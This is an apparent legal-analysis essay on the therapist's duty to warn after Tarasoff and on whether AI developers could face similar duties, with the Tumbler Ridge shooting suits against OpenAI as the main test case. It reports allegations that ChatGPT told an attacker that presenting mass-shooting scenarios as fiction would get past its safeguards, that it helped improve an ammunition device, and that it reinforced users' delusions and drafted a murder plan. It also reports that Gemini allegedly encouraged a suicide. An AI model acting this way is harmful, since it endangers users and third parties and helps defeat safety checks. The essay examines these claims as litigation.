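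A duty to protect can require more than a warning, for example when the victim has no way to escape. It can also require less, since a therapist who gets the patient into hospital may not need to warn anyone. Moore and his colleagues called the police, but the court still let Tarasoff's parents argue that the therapists should have warned her once they knew that Poddar was free. The therapists had relied for her safety on officers who, the court ruled, had no legal duty to warn her. Justice Mosk, who agreed with the result on narrow grounds, doubted that the law should require therapists to do more than call the police.

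### How the court reached the duty

The court started from the common-law rule that people need not control the conduct of others or warn anyone endangered by it. The judges called this rule morally questionable, but explained that it survives because it is hard to decide whom to blame when fifty people might have helped and none did. Courts have therefore kept the rule and added exceptions for "special relationships", which make one party responsible for controlling or protecting another.

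The tie can be to the victim or to the dangerous person. The therapists had no tie to Tarasoff, so her parents' claim depended on the tie to Poddar. Earlier Californian cases had involved both ties, as when the state placed a violent youth with a foster mother without telling her about his past. Courts elsewhere had accepted a tie to the dangerous person alone. Some had held doctors liable to people who caught a disease from a patient after the doctor carelessly failed to diagnose it. A federal court in North Dakota had held the Veterans Administration liable after it placed a mental patient on a farm without telling the farmer about his background, and the patient borrowed a car and killed his own wife. The California Supreme Court concluded that a therapist's tie to the patient was enough.

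The duty begins when the therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that the patient poses a serious danger of violence. The American Psychiatric Association objected that therapists are bad at predicting violence and predict it too often. The court replied that a therapist needs only the ordinary skill of the profession, and that a wrong prediction does not prove negligence. It added that a mistaken warning harms the patient much less than mistaken confinement. A year earlier, the same court had required proof beyond reasonable doubt before the state could commit someone as a mentally disordered sex offender, but it saw no need for a similar requirement before a therapist could warn someone. The court considered unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives that warnings might save.

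The same reasoning favours a lower threshold for a private warning than for a police visit. However, the judges did not estimate how many unnecessary warnings their rule would produce. Their case was also easy, because Moore and his colleagues had concluded that Poddar was dangerous.

The victim must also be foreseeable. A therapist does not always have to question the patient or investigate to identify the victim, but cannot ignore an identity that "a moment's reflection" would reveal.

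The remaining issue was confidentiality. California's legislature had decided in 1965 that a patient's words lose their legal privilege if the therapist reasonably believes that the patient is dangerous and that disclosure is necessary to prevent harm. This provision did not require disclosure, but the court treated it as evidence that the legislature ranked safety above secrecy, and concluded that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins." Even then, the therapist should reveal only what the danger requires, and do so discreetly.

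The judges acknowledged that they were making policy. They wrote that legal duties are "not discoverable facts of nature" but conclusions that someone should be liable for a certain kind of harm. The most important consideration was whether the defendant could foresee the harm. Other considerations included how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it, moral blame, the burden of the duty, its consequences for the community and the availability of insurance. A court could weigh the same considerations for another occupation and reach a different answer.

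### The dissent

Justice Clark, joined by Justice McComb, predicted that the new duty would cause more violence than it prevented. Like Edwards after him, he expected patients to avoid treatment or hide their violent thoughts. He added that if a therapist issued a warning, the patient would lose the trust that treatment depended on.

He expected this to affect far more people than the few who are truly dangerous, because many patients make threats. When in doubt, a therapist who could be sued for staying silent but saw little risk in speaking would warn someone or have the patient committed. Clark cited an estimate that hospitals already confined as many as twenty harmless people for every one who would commit a violent act. He also cited a study of 989 patients whom psychiatrists had judged too dangerous for ordinary mental hospitals. A court decision forced the state to transfer them there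 anyway, and over the next year only seven did or threatened anything serious enough to be sent back.

The study is good evidence that psychiatrists overestimated the danger, but it is weaker evidence about outpatients like Poddar, because most of the 989 were probably still in hospital for much of that year. In a survey Clark cited, five out of seven people said they would tell a psychiatrist less without an assurance of confidentiality. This is also weaker evidence about the effect of *Tarasoff*, which removes the assurance only for serious threats.

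The majority called the prediction speculative. Psychiatrists had forecast the same damage when the court allowed some disclosure of patients' communications in 1970, but it had not occurred. Neither side had measured the effect on violence. Edwards's study of homicide rates later gave Clark some support.

Clark also had a legal objection. A Californian statute on mental health services made patients' records confidential, and none of its few exceptions allowed a therapist to warn a private citizen. Patients could sue over a breach, so Clark thought therapists would now face a lawsuit whether or not they gave a warning. The majority answered that the statute did not cover the therapy Poddar had received. Clark's worry was still reasonable. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* mentions a psychiatrist who gave a *Tarasoff* warning and was then held liable for breach of confidentiality.

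Mosk took a position between the two. He accepted a duty for therapists who actually predict violence, but not for those who should have predicted it and didn't. Extending the duty to that second group, he said, would take the law into "the wonderland of clairvoyance". California's legislature later came close to adopting his view.

### Threats to no one in particular

The same court limited the duty four years later, in a case about a county that had released a teenage offender. The youth had said that he would kill a young child in the neighbourhood if released, but did not say which one. The county let him go home to his mother on temporary leave without warning her, the police or the neighbours. Within 24 hours he killed a boy who lived a few doors away.

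In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a majority of the California Supreme Court held that the county had no duty to warn anyone, because such a duty requires a "named or readily identifiable victim or group of victims" who can be warned effectively. California had about 315,000 people on probation in 1977, and the judges thought the public would stop paying attention if officials issued a warning about every released offender who had a violent history and had made a general threat. They also considered who else could be warned and rejected each option, because the police would have had no duty to act, parents already told their children to beware of strangers, and the offender's mother was unlikely to tell her neighbours that her son was a danger to them.

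Justice Tobriner, who had written *Tarasoff*, dissented. He argued that the county owed a duty of care to everyone it could foresee might be hurt, and that the lack of a named victim affected only how it should protect them. It could have warned the mother, who might then have watched her son and kept him away from small children. The majority replied that nobody could expect her to supervise a boy of nearly 18 every minute. I think Tobriner's argument is stronger on any ordinary view of risk, because one conversation with one parent would have taken almost no effort and would not have added to a flood of public warnings.

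### California's statute

In 1983 the court widened the duty again, to cover people close to the target of a threat. In that case, a psychologist's patient had shot a woman whose young child was sitting beside her. Therapists pressed for relief, and in 1985 California's legislature passed section 43.92 of the Civil Code to end liability for a mere failure to predict violence. The section protects therapists from liability for failing to predict, warn of or protect against a patient's violence, unless the patient has communicated "a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim".

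In *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004), the California Court of Appeal had to decide what counts as a communication from the patient. Geno Colello was in despair because his former girlfriend was seeing another man, Keith Ewing. On June 21, 2001, Colello told his father that he was considering harming Ewing, and his father told Colello's therapist, David Goldstein. Goldstein arranged for Colello to enter hospital that evening. The hospital's psychiatrist discharged him the next day, although Goldstein urged him not to, and the day after that Colello killed Ewing and himself.

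Goldstein argued that the statute protected him because Colello had never made the threat to him directly. The trial judge agreed, but the appeal court held that a threat can count if the therapist hears it from a member of the patient's immediate family who shares it to help with treatment. Goldstein had found the father's account credible enough to put Colello in hospital, so it made little sense to treat the same account as irrelevant to Ewing's safety. The court left open whether the account was serious enough to require a warning. The case still shows the risk of relying on another professional to contain the danger, since Goldstein's plan failed in less than two days.

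In 2013 California reworded the duty from "warn and protect" to "protect". As Lior explains, a therapist meets it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the threatened person and the police. This is a safe harbour, a rule that shields people from liability if they follow set steps. A therapist who protects the victim in another way may have to defend that choice in court.

### Victims whom the patient never named

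Washington State went in the opposite direction. Jan DeMeerleer had been a patient of the psychiatrist Howard Ashby for nine years and had spoken of killing himself and others. In 2005, after vandals damaged his truck, he waited for them at the scene with two loaded guns. His family took the guns away, and his mother told Ashby that her son's thoughts had turned from suicide to homicide. But DeMeerleer never told Ashby that he wanted to hurt his partner, Rebecca Schiering, or her children. At his last appointment, in April 2010, he said that he was stable. Schiering left him for good that July, and within two days he had killed her and her nine-year-old son Philip, tried to kill another of her sons, and killed himself.

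In *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016), the Washington Supreme Court held that Ashby had a duty to take reasonable care to protect DeMeerleer's foreseeable victims. A jury had to decide whether Schiering and her children were foreseeable victims, and the case could proceed even though DeMeerleer had not threatened them. The alleged failures mainly concerned DeMeerleer's care rather than a warning. The family's expert said that Ashby should have asked more about DeMeerleer's suicidal thoughts and scheduled follow-up appointments, which might have revealed the danger or prevented it.

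This protects partners and children whom a violent patient never mentions but who may be in as much danger as anyone he names. But it also leaves therapists unsure whom they must protect until a jury decides. The same claim would probably have failed in California under section 43.92, because DeMeerleer had not threatened an identifiable person.

### Must, may or neither

Lior counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit them to and four that do neither. In ten of the states that recognise a duty, it rests on court rulings rather than a statute. Other counts differ, partly because states change their laws and partly because some laws are hard to classify. The insurer Coverys lists Maine, Nevada, North Carolina and North Dakota as the four without a duty. In 2014, however, Johnson and colleagues listed six states without guidance, not including North Carolina.

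States in the same group can have quite different rules. Some require an imminent danger and others a serious one. Some require a specific threat, while others require only that the therapist can identify a likely victim.

Texas law lets therapists disclose a threat but does not require them to, according to Coverys. Under such a rule, Moore could have called the police, as he did, and done nothing more, and Tarasoff's parents would probably have had no claim against him. This discretion is useful when a therapist knows the patient well and has good reason to think a warning would make an attack more likely. But it also protects a therapist who says nothing because speaking up would be awkward, and the person in danger cannot tell which reason the therapist had.

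Canada's leading case also concerns permission to disclose. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), a man accused of violently assaulting a prostitute described to a doctor hired by his lawyers a plan to kidnap and kill other prostitutes in one part of Vancouver. Solicitor-client privilege, one of the strongest protections in Canadian law, covered the conversation, so the doctor asked the courts for permission to reveal it. The Supreme Court of Canada allowed disclosure where there is a clear, serious and imminent danger to an identifiable person or group. The parts of the doctor's evidence unrelated to the danger stayed secret.

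The Canadian court accepted prostitutes in one district as an identifiable group, although the Californian judges had found the children in James F.'s neighbourhood too vague a group. The difference makes some sense, because a doctor who merely has permission to speak can tell the police about a danger to many people, whereas a doctor with a duty to warn might owe damages to any of those people they failed to warn. The Canadian judges also took "imminent" to require only a sense of urgency, which a plan for a later date could create.

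### The features of therapy that support the duty

Judges and legislatures have relied on eight features of a therapist's position. Each suggests a question about any other business or profession that learns of a danger.

1. A continuing relationship with the dangerous person. Washington's courts look for a "definite, established, and continuing relationship" or an ability to control the wrongdoer, according to the lawyer Schiewe. Does the other party know its client over time, or only serve the client briefly?
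2. Influence over that person. A therapist can change the treatment or seek a place in hospital. What can the other party do to reduce the danger, apart from telling someone?
3. A professional standard. Courts can ask what a competent therapist would have recognised and done. Do accepted standards exist for the other party's work?
4. Private knowledge. The therapist may know of a threat that the victim has not heard about. How often would the other party be telling people something new?
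5. Danger to life or limb. All the therapist cases here ended in shootings or killings, and California's statute covers only physical violence. Is the harm comparable, or is it a loss of money, data or privacy?
6. A victim whom the therapist can identify. California insists on this and Washington asks only for a foreseeable victim. Can the other party find the person in danger without a long investigation?
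7. Confidentiality with an exception. The law lets therapists reveal a secret to prevent serious harm, but patients may hide their thoughts as a result. May the other party lawfully disclose what it knows, and how would its clients react?
8. A manageable number of cases. A therapist can consider each patient individually, while the judges in *Thompson* feared a flood of warnings about probationers. Could the other party judge each case on its facts?

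## Would a court impose a similar duty on an AI developer?

By early December 2026, no court had decided whether an AI developer has a legal duty to act when a user threatens someone. American courts would probably not treat a developer like a therapist just because users confide in its model. A plaintiff has a better chance if the model helped the user prepare an attack and the developer's staff knew about it. In most of the current lawsuits, the plaintiffs say that OpenAI should have told the police or built a safer product, not that it should have warned the target.

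### How a Californian court would look for a duty

Many of the cases are in California, where OpenAI has its headquarters. The state's leading recent decision on the duty to protect others is *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021). Three athletes whose coach had sexually abused them as teenagers sued the United States Olympic Committee and USA Taekwondo, the sport's governing body, for failing to protect them. The California Supreme Court set out a two-step test. A plaintiff must first show a recognised reason why the defendant had to protect her, such as a special relationship or the defendant's own part in creating the danger. The court then asks whether policy considerations, such as the burden on defendants, justify limiting or cancelling the duty.

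The second step can only remove an existing duty, so a plaintiff can't win just by showing that a developer foresaw a killing and could have prevented it with a phone call.

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers, lists the recognised reasons for imposing a duty in its Restatements of Torts, which don't bind judges but often persuade them. Four of these reasons could apply to an AI developer: it has a relationship with the user, it has a relationship with the target, it helped to create the danger, or it undertook to protect people.

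### A special relationship with the user

The Third Restatement names four relationships that can make one party responsible for the danger another poses: a parent and a dependent child, a custodian and someone in custody, an employer and an employee whose job makes the harm easier to commit, and a mental health professional and a patient. Courts may add others. They look for an ongoing relationship with the dangerous person and some power over that person.

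A plaintiff could argue that a developer has both. Some users talk to a chatbot every day for months and tell it things they have told nobody else. The developer can read those conversations, change how the model responds and end the user's access. In *Brown*, the claim against USA Taekwondo survived because coaches had to register with the organisation, which could bar them from the sport.

But banning a coach from taekwondo takes away the coach's access to athletes, whereas closing a man's ChatGPT account doesn't stop him from driving to his former wife's house. OpenAI's relationship with its users is also distant. It has more than a billion users, according to Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive quoted by MobileSyrup, and its staff have never dealt with most of them. If an ordinary account created a special relationship, an email account or a phone contract might too, and courts have been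 unwilling to accept that.

*Brown* also suggests that a claim might fail against a developer whose model runs inside another company's app. The claim against the Olympic Committee failed because the committee could put pressure on USA Taekwondo but had no direct control over the coach. A developer that can cut off an app but can't identify or ban its users is in much the same position.

### A special relationship with the target

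A duty can also arise from the defendant's relationship with the victim. The Third Restatement's list of such relationships includes innkeepers and guests, schools and students, landlords and tenants, and businesses and visitors to their premises. In 2018 the California Supreme Court held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence during classes, after one student stabbed another in a chemistry laboratory in Los Angeles. Guests, students, tenants and visitors depend on the defendant for their safety in a place it controls. The target of AI misuse usually has no connection with the developer.

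Victims may lose a failure-to-warn claim even if they are the company's customers. An aspiring model had a profile on Model Mayhem, a networking site owned by Internet Brands. Two men who used the site to find victims lured her to Florida with a fake audition, then drugged and raped her. She said that Internet Brands had known about the men for months and had not warned its members. In *Doe v. Internet Brands* (2016), a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230, the law that protects online services from liability for what other people post, did not block her claim. The court did not decide whether California law gave the company a duty to warn her. The case went back to the trial judge, who found no special relationship between the site and its members and dismissed her claim that November.

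Supporters of a duty to warn can cite the appeal ruling, but the trial judge's decision is a bad sign for them. Few targets of AI misuse will have a stronger claim to a relationship with the developer than the woman had with the company. She was a member of its site, the company allegedly knew how the men operated, and it could have emailed every member at little cost.

### Having helped to create the danger

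Under the Third Restatement, someone whose conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to reduce it, even if the conduct was blameless. They can't avoid this duty by claiming to be a bystander. If a car breaks down just past a blind bend, for example, the driver should warn the traffic behind.

In 1975 the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station that had offered prizes to the first listeners to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to find the disc jockey killed a motorist by forcing him off the road. The station had no special relationship with the teenagers or the motorist, but it had encouraged the race.

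This route best fits misuse of a model. A user who only confesses a plan to ChatGPT is using it like a diary. But if the user asks how to get past the target's alarm and gets a useful answer, the developer's product has added to the danger, and warning the target is one way to reduce it.

Developers can reply that a model is a general tool and that the user could have found the same help elsewhere. Their best precedent is *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019). Wesley Greer used an anonymous social network to ask where to buy heroin. The site notified him when a dealer replied, and he died after taking heroin that contained fentanyl. His mother argued that the site had steered him towards the dealer and that the company knew people sold drugs there. The federal appeals court ruled that the company owed him no duty, because the site's recommendations and notifications worked the same way whatever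 the topic and did not create the risk. A year earlier, a Californian appeal court had rejected a similar claim against Apple by a family whose car was hit by a driver using FaceTime, its video-calling app.

A chatbot differs from the site in *Dyroff* because it writes the answers and tailors them to the user. *Dyroff* is still a good guide to how a court would rule if the model refused to help or gave only facts that anyone could look up, but a poor one if the model worked out how to kill a particular person.

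### Having undertaken to protect people

Someone with no duty to help can acquire one by starting to help. The Restatements apply this rule to anyone who takes on a service they should recognise as necessary to protect others. A third party hurt by careless work can recover damages if the carelessness increased the risk, if the defendant had taken over a duty that someone else owed the third party, or if someone relied on the work.

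OpenAI employs people to review threats of violence and tells the public that it refers serious cases to the police. Plaintiffs argue that by doing so it took on the job of protecting people, and that it did the job badly. But a developer that closes an account and tells nobody has usually left the target no worse off than if it had never reviewed the account, and it hasn't taken over the police's job. Reliance is also hard to show when the victims didn't know that anyone was reading the conversations. OpenAI's statement that it "may refer" cases to the police dates from August 2025, two months after it banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker, so nobody could have relied on it then. A school or police force might have relied on it later, though the plaintiffs would need evidence of this.

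A promise to a particular victim gives a stronger basis for a claim. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a woman complained to Yahoo about fake profiles that her former boyfriend had posted with nude photographs of her. A Yahoo employee said she would have them removed, but Yahoo left them up for about two more months. The appeals court held that Section 230 blocked the woman's claim that Yahoo had carelessly performed a service, but not a claim that it had broken a promise. A target might be able to make a similar claim against an AI developer that told them it would deal with the user.

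One drawback of this route is that it makes a company with a review team easier to sue than a company that never looks.

### Section 230 and product liability

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The law probably gives a developer little protection for what its model writes. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law as members of Congress, have said that it does not cover generative AI, but judges don't have to agree with them.

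The user's messages come from someone other than the developer. But a plaintiff who says the developer should have warned her isn't blaming it for publishing those messages, which only the user was meant to see. *Internet Brands* supports this argument up to a point. The company in that case had allegedly heard about the two men from an outside source, so a duty to warn would not have required it to monitor its members' posts. A duty to search every conversation for threats would be harder to reconcile with Section 230 than a duty to act on threats that staff have already read.

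Other plaintiffs avoid the question of relationships by claiming that the chatbot is a defective product. A manufacturer can be liable to bystanders injured by a defect, even if it has no connection with them. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design rather than about the ideas its characters expressed.

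These suits often include a claim called "failure to warn", which concerns what a manufacturer tells users and the public about the dangers of its product, not whether it warns a target. A notice that long conversations may reinforce delusions would be a product warning. A developer could show that notice to every user without telling a woman that one of them was planning to kill her.

### Tumbler Ridge

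The largest test of these theories concerns the school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In June 2025 OpenAI flagged and banned the future attacker's account after she described scenarios involving gun violence. Its staff debated whether to tell the police, but the company decided the case fell short of its threshold for doing so, as Lior explains. She later opened a second account.

On February 10, 2026, the 18-year-old attacker killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Dozens of people were injured. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack, and The Associated Press (2026) reported that the company acknowledged it had considered alerting them earlier.

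The parents of a critically wounded girl sued in March, and seven families sued in San Francisco's federal court in April. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI then left a mediation process, and he called its departure inexcusable (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). On September 2, thirty people who had been present at the shooting, including students, filed their own suits. They accuse OpenAI's executives of caring more about the company's public image than about public safety (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, 2026).

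The province and the local school board sued OpenAI on September 21, seeking payment for policing, health care, demolishing the school and building a new one. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counts this as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case in the San Francisco court and notes that its eight claims match, in order, the first eight in a family's earlier complaint. The table shows six of the province and school board's claims. All the allegations are unproven.

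| Claim | Allegation | Main difficulty for the plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to warn the police | Reviewers saw a credible risk and advised telling the police, but OpenAI's leadership refused | No court has extended *Tarasoff* to an AI company |
| Negligent entrustment | OpenAI supplied ChatGPT again to someone it had banned for violent misuse | The rule usually covers things like cars and guns, and OpenAI may not have known who opened the second account |
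| Aiding and abetting | OpenAI kept serving her despite what it knew | They must prove actual knowledge |
| Failure to warn users and the public | OpenAI did not disclose known risks | Someone would have had to see the warning and intervene |
| Negligent undertaking | OpenAI said it would detect and refer threats, then did so carelessly | They must show that someone relied on it or that it increased the risk |
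| Defective design | ChatGPT validated users to keep them engaged and did not refuse reliably | They must show that a safer design was feasible |

None of these is a claim that OpenAI should have warned the people at the school. The first is the closest to *Tarasoff*, but it concerns referral to the police. If the plaintiffs won on it, developers would have a duty to alert the police, but targets would still depend on officers to warn them. The claim may also conflict with *Thompson*, in which California's Supreme Court found no duty to warn the police or anyone else about a youth who had threatened to kill an unnamed child. Much will depend on whether the attacker's conversations pointed to a particular school or person.

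The allegation about OpenAI's leadership, which Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* also reports, could matter as much as the legal theory. Courts worry about requiring people to predict violence. But if OpenAI's own reviewers had predicted it and asked to call the police, even Justice Mosk's narrower version of the therapist's duty, which covers only dangers the therapist actually foresaw, might apply. Kwon says OpenAI leaves the hardest decisions to people but gives them standards that limit their discretion. If those standards are written, a jury could compare them with what staff did to help decide whether the company had been careless.

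### OpenAI's defence and the chat logs

In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the victims' and families' suits so that they could proceed in British Columbia. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the witnesses and records are there, and that the cases raise questions about the province's police, schools, mental health treatment and gun laws. It's a little odd for OpenAI to argue that the province's courts are the best place for the case when the province itself has chosen to sue in California.

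OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, also tried to keep the attacker's conversations out of the public court file. On December 3 the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, rejected a blanket seal. OpenAI had cited the police investigation and Canadian privacy law, but the police had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. OpenAI had also failed to show that the Stored Communications Act, an American law on the privacy of electronic messages, applied to ChatGPT. The judge called ChatGPT's responses to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues" a central issue, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

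Corley ordered the plaintiffs to file their amended complaints and most of their briefs publicly on December 8, without the names of third parties or instructions for making weapons. The complete logs remained under seal while the two sides negotiated further redactions.

On December 7 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that it had no legal duty to alert the police. It denied having the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The attacker complained about updates that made ChatGPT more cautious and said she would use another company's model.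 Her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

The refusals help OpenAI argue that its safeguards often worked. They are less helpful on whether it could foresee violence, because a user who makes 1,800 forbidden requests shows many signs of trouble. OpenAI can reply that a refusal by software doesn't mean any employee knew.

The magazine Mother Jones has reported conversations that would help the plaintiffs. In one, ChatGPT allegedly praised an ammunition device that she had 3D-printed and later advised her on how to improve it. In another, it allegedly told her that presenting mass-shooting scenarios as fiction would bypass its safeguards. If the logs contain these exchanges, the claim that OpenAI helped create the danger would be much stronger than the comparison with a therapist.

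The plaintiffs would still have to prove that a report to the police would have made a difference. Because more than seven months passed between the ban and the shooting, they would need evidence that officers would probably have taken some step, such as removing guns or arranging treatment, whose effects would have lasted until February.

### If Canadian law applies

If OpenAI succeeds in moving the cases, a Canadian court would ask whether the harm was foreseeable, whether the parties were close enough for a duty to be fair, and whether policy reasons weigh against one. Canadian law also generally doesn't hold people responsible for others' conduct. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts of a private party owed no duty to a teenager whom a drunk guest injured on the way home. But it described exceptions for people who invite others into a risk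 they created or control, for relationships of supervision, and for businesses with responsibilities to the public. A plaintiff could argue that the first and third exceptions apply to a company that offers a chatbot to a billion people.

Canada also has a case that is much closer to the question of warning targets. In 1998 an Ontario judge held the Toronto police liable to a woman who had been raped by a serial rapist who climbed in from balconies. Before the attack, detectives had decided not to warn her neighbourhood because they feared that a warning would cause panic and scare the man off. She wasn't a named target, but she belonged to a small group of women whom the police could have warned. The case is only a partial precedent because police have duties to the public that a software company does not.

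### Victims who were easier to identify

In the North Carolina case, ChatGPT allegedly reinforced a woman's delusions that her husband was abusive and would leave her with nothing if they divorced, then drew up a plan for her to kill him and avoid being caught. Law360 reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of putting engagement ahead of safety. Anyone who read those messages would know who was in danger, and the alleged plan goes far beyond the neutral features in *Dyroff*. The plaintiff would still need to show that OpenAI's staff knew, or should have known, about the conversation. Without that, the argument that OpenAI should have warned the husband is weak, even though the argument that ChatGPT was a dangerous product is strong.

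Suzanne Adams, who was 83, would also have been easy to find. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her in the home they shared in Connecticut and then killed himself. Their estates' suits allege that ChatGPT spent months confirming Soelberg's belief that his family was spying on him and that Adams wanted to kill him. OpenAI argued that the federal suit by Soelberg's estate should give way to the state suit by Adams's. Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal suit continue in 2026, partly because the risk that OpenAI knew about "may not be the same" for Soelberg's suicide as for Adams's death, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

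Both estates rely on product claims and similar negligence claims, so the "failure to warn" they allege concerns ChatGPT's dangers. A separate duty to contact Adams would depend on whether OpenAI knew what her son was writing. Seeborg's distinction would also matter, because a developer might realise that a delusional user was at risk of suicide without realising that he was a danger to anyone else.

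A stalking victim has also sued OpenAI, saying she had alerted the company to her stalker. Her case avoids two of the usual problems, since OpenAI would have known who the target was and wouldn't have had to read conversations to find the threat. But she already knew about the danger and needed OpenAI to stop helping the user, so her suit is a better test of a duty to protect than of a duty to warn. If the company promised her it would act, *Barnes* may also help her.

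The shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 is at the other extreme. A woman whose husband died there says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what he intended and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defence is stronger than it would be at Tumbler Ridge, where staff had reviewed and banned the account months earlier. OpenAI also invokes the First Amendment, and the widow answers that free speech cannot protect its conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The First Amendment defence fits a claim about ChatGPT's answers better than a claim that OpenAI failed to warn anyone.

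### Lior's narrow duty and its critics

Lior's proposed duty begins only after people have reviewed a flagged case, so it would fit Tumbler Ridge relatively easily. Lior argues that it conflicts less with an AI company's role than with a therapist's, because companies promise their users less confidentiality. The duty would also let courts ask whether the company behaved reasonably, without first having to decide whether a chatbot is a product or identify a defect in a system whose workings are hard to explain.

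The duty could include restricting access to the chatbot or telling the authorities or an emergency contact. Lior would consider extending it to suicide. He discusses *Gavalas v. Google*, in which a father alleges that the Gemini chatbot encouraged his son, Jonathan, to kill himself so that he and Gemini could be together. Jonathan had reportedly uploaded photographs of knives, and Google's systems had flagged his account repeatedly without restricting it. But flags alone wouldn't trigger the narrow version of the duty. The father would have to show that a person had reviewed them, or that Google should have made sure someone did.

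Lior also raises serious objections to such a duty. Violence is hard to predict and victims are hard to identify. A broad duty could also encourage companies to monitor users more closely and give governments access to what they find. A company might even stop reviewing conversations to avoid acquiring the knowledge that creates the duty. Lior expects courts to reject wilful blindness when the dangers are well known. This is probably right for a company that shuts down its review team after a lawsuit, but less clear for one that never had a team or that promised its customers not to keep their data.

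Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, criticised the appeal ruling in *Internet Brands* for opening a gap in Section 230. He worried that plaintiffs could describe almost any complaint about users' behaviour as a failure to warn, and that services would respond with warnings so general that nobody would read them. This is a good argument against a duty to warn every member of a website about every known criminal, but a weaker one against a duty to contact one person after staff have concluded that a particular user may hurt that person.

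In *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, lawyer Kyla Lee says she thinks the province's legal theory is new and faces real obstacles. The province's suits against tobacco and opioid companies each had a statute written for the purpose. Sharma notes that the province cites no such statute against OpenAI and relies on California's common law.

Lior's proposal would be easier to defend if the duty began when reviewers concluded that there was a serious danger to someone they could identify, rather than with human review alone. Reviewers dismiss many of the cases they read, and this change would mean courts didn't have to second-guess every dismissal. However, a company could still escape liability by training its reviewers to reach that conclusion rarely.

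### When the target is a hacked company

A company that loses only money or data has a much weaker claim. The Restatement rules on creating a danger and undertaking to protect people cover physical harm, and courts imposed the duty on therapists in order to prevent violence. California also generally bars negligence claims for purely financial loss. In 2019 its Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses near Los Angeles that lost customers when a gas leak drove residents away. The court feared that allowing such claims would leave no sensible limit on who could sue. A developer could make the same argument about a breach that spread from one software provider to 200 clients and then to their customers.

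An exception applies when the defendant was carrying out a transaction meant to benefit the plaintiff. For example, a contractor who delays renovating a building may owe lost profits to the restaurant that rents it. A hacker's subscription to Claude is not meant to benefit the retailer whose database he copies. The retailer would have a better argument if it were also Anthropic's customer and their contract promised security alerts.

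Banks are a close comparison because they too can see a customer using their service to cheat a stranger. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a California appeals court held that a bank has no duty to non-customers to investigate or disclose a customer's suspicious activity. A bank can be liable for aiding a fraud only if it actually knew about the specific wrong and gave substantial help.

The same rule could make a developer liable if it kept serving a hacker after its staff had watched him steal a company's records. The developer could avoid that liability by closing the account. It would have no similar legal reason to call the company, even if the stolen password still worked and a warning could stop the theft.

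The answer might be different if the hacked organisation were a hospital. An attack that shut down its systems could injure patients, and the rules on physical harm might then apply. The developer wouldn't know the patients' names, but it would know which hospital to warn, and the hospital could move them or switch to backup equipment. If the developer's model had also contributed to the break-in, a patient's family would have a much stronger case over the failure to warn than a hacked retailer would.

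## Do notification and reporting statutes already require a warning?

No breach-notification or incident-reporting law in California, New York or the European Union clearly requires an AI developer to warn the person or organisation its user is targeting. Breach-notification laws require the organisation that held the stolen data to tell the people affected. Incident-reporting laws require reports to an authority, but they don't require the authority to tell the target. The law is least clear when a hacker uploads stolen records to a model, because the developer may then hold the victim's data too.

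### California's rule for stolen data

Section 1798.82 of California's Civil Code covers anyone who does business in the state and "owns or licenses" computerised personal information. If an unauthorised person acquires the information, or the business reasonably believes that one has, it must tell the Californians affected. Data Protection Report's *California tightens data breach notification timelines imposes 30 day notice requirement* (2025) explains that, since January 1, 2026, the business has had 30 calendar days to do so from when it discovers the breach or receives notice of it. The law previously prohibited unreasonable delay but set no number of days.

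A business that keeps information belonging to someone else has to tell the owner about a breach immediately, and the owner then tells the individuals. If this law applied to a breach like the one at the software provider with roughly 200 clients, the provider would notify its clients and each client would notify its own customers.

The business must send notices even if it thinks the theft will do no harm. But the law protects only certain kinds of information. The text on CounselStack lists a person's name combined with an item such as a social security number, driver's licence number, medical information or card number with its security code. It also lists a username or email address together with the password to an online account. The law would not cover a stolen list of a party's supporters that contained only names, phone numbers and political opinions. The law covers encrypted data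 only if the thief probably has the key.

A business may delay its notices if the police determine that they would impede a criminal investigation, and the law sets no limit on the length of the delay. It may also take more than 30 days if it needs the time to work out what the thief took and to secure its systems.

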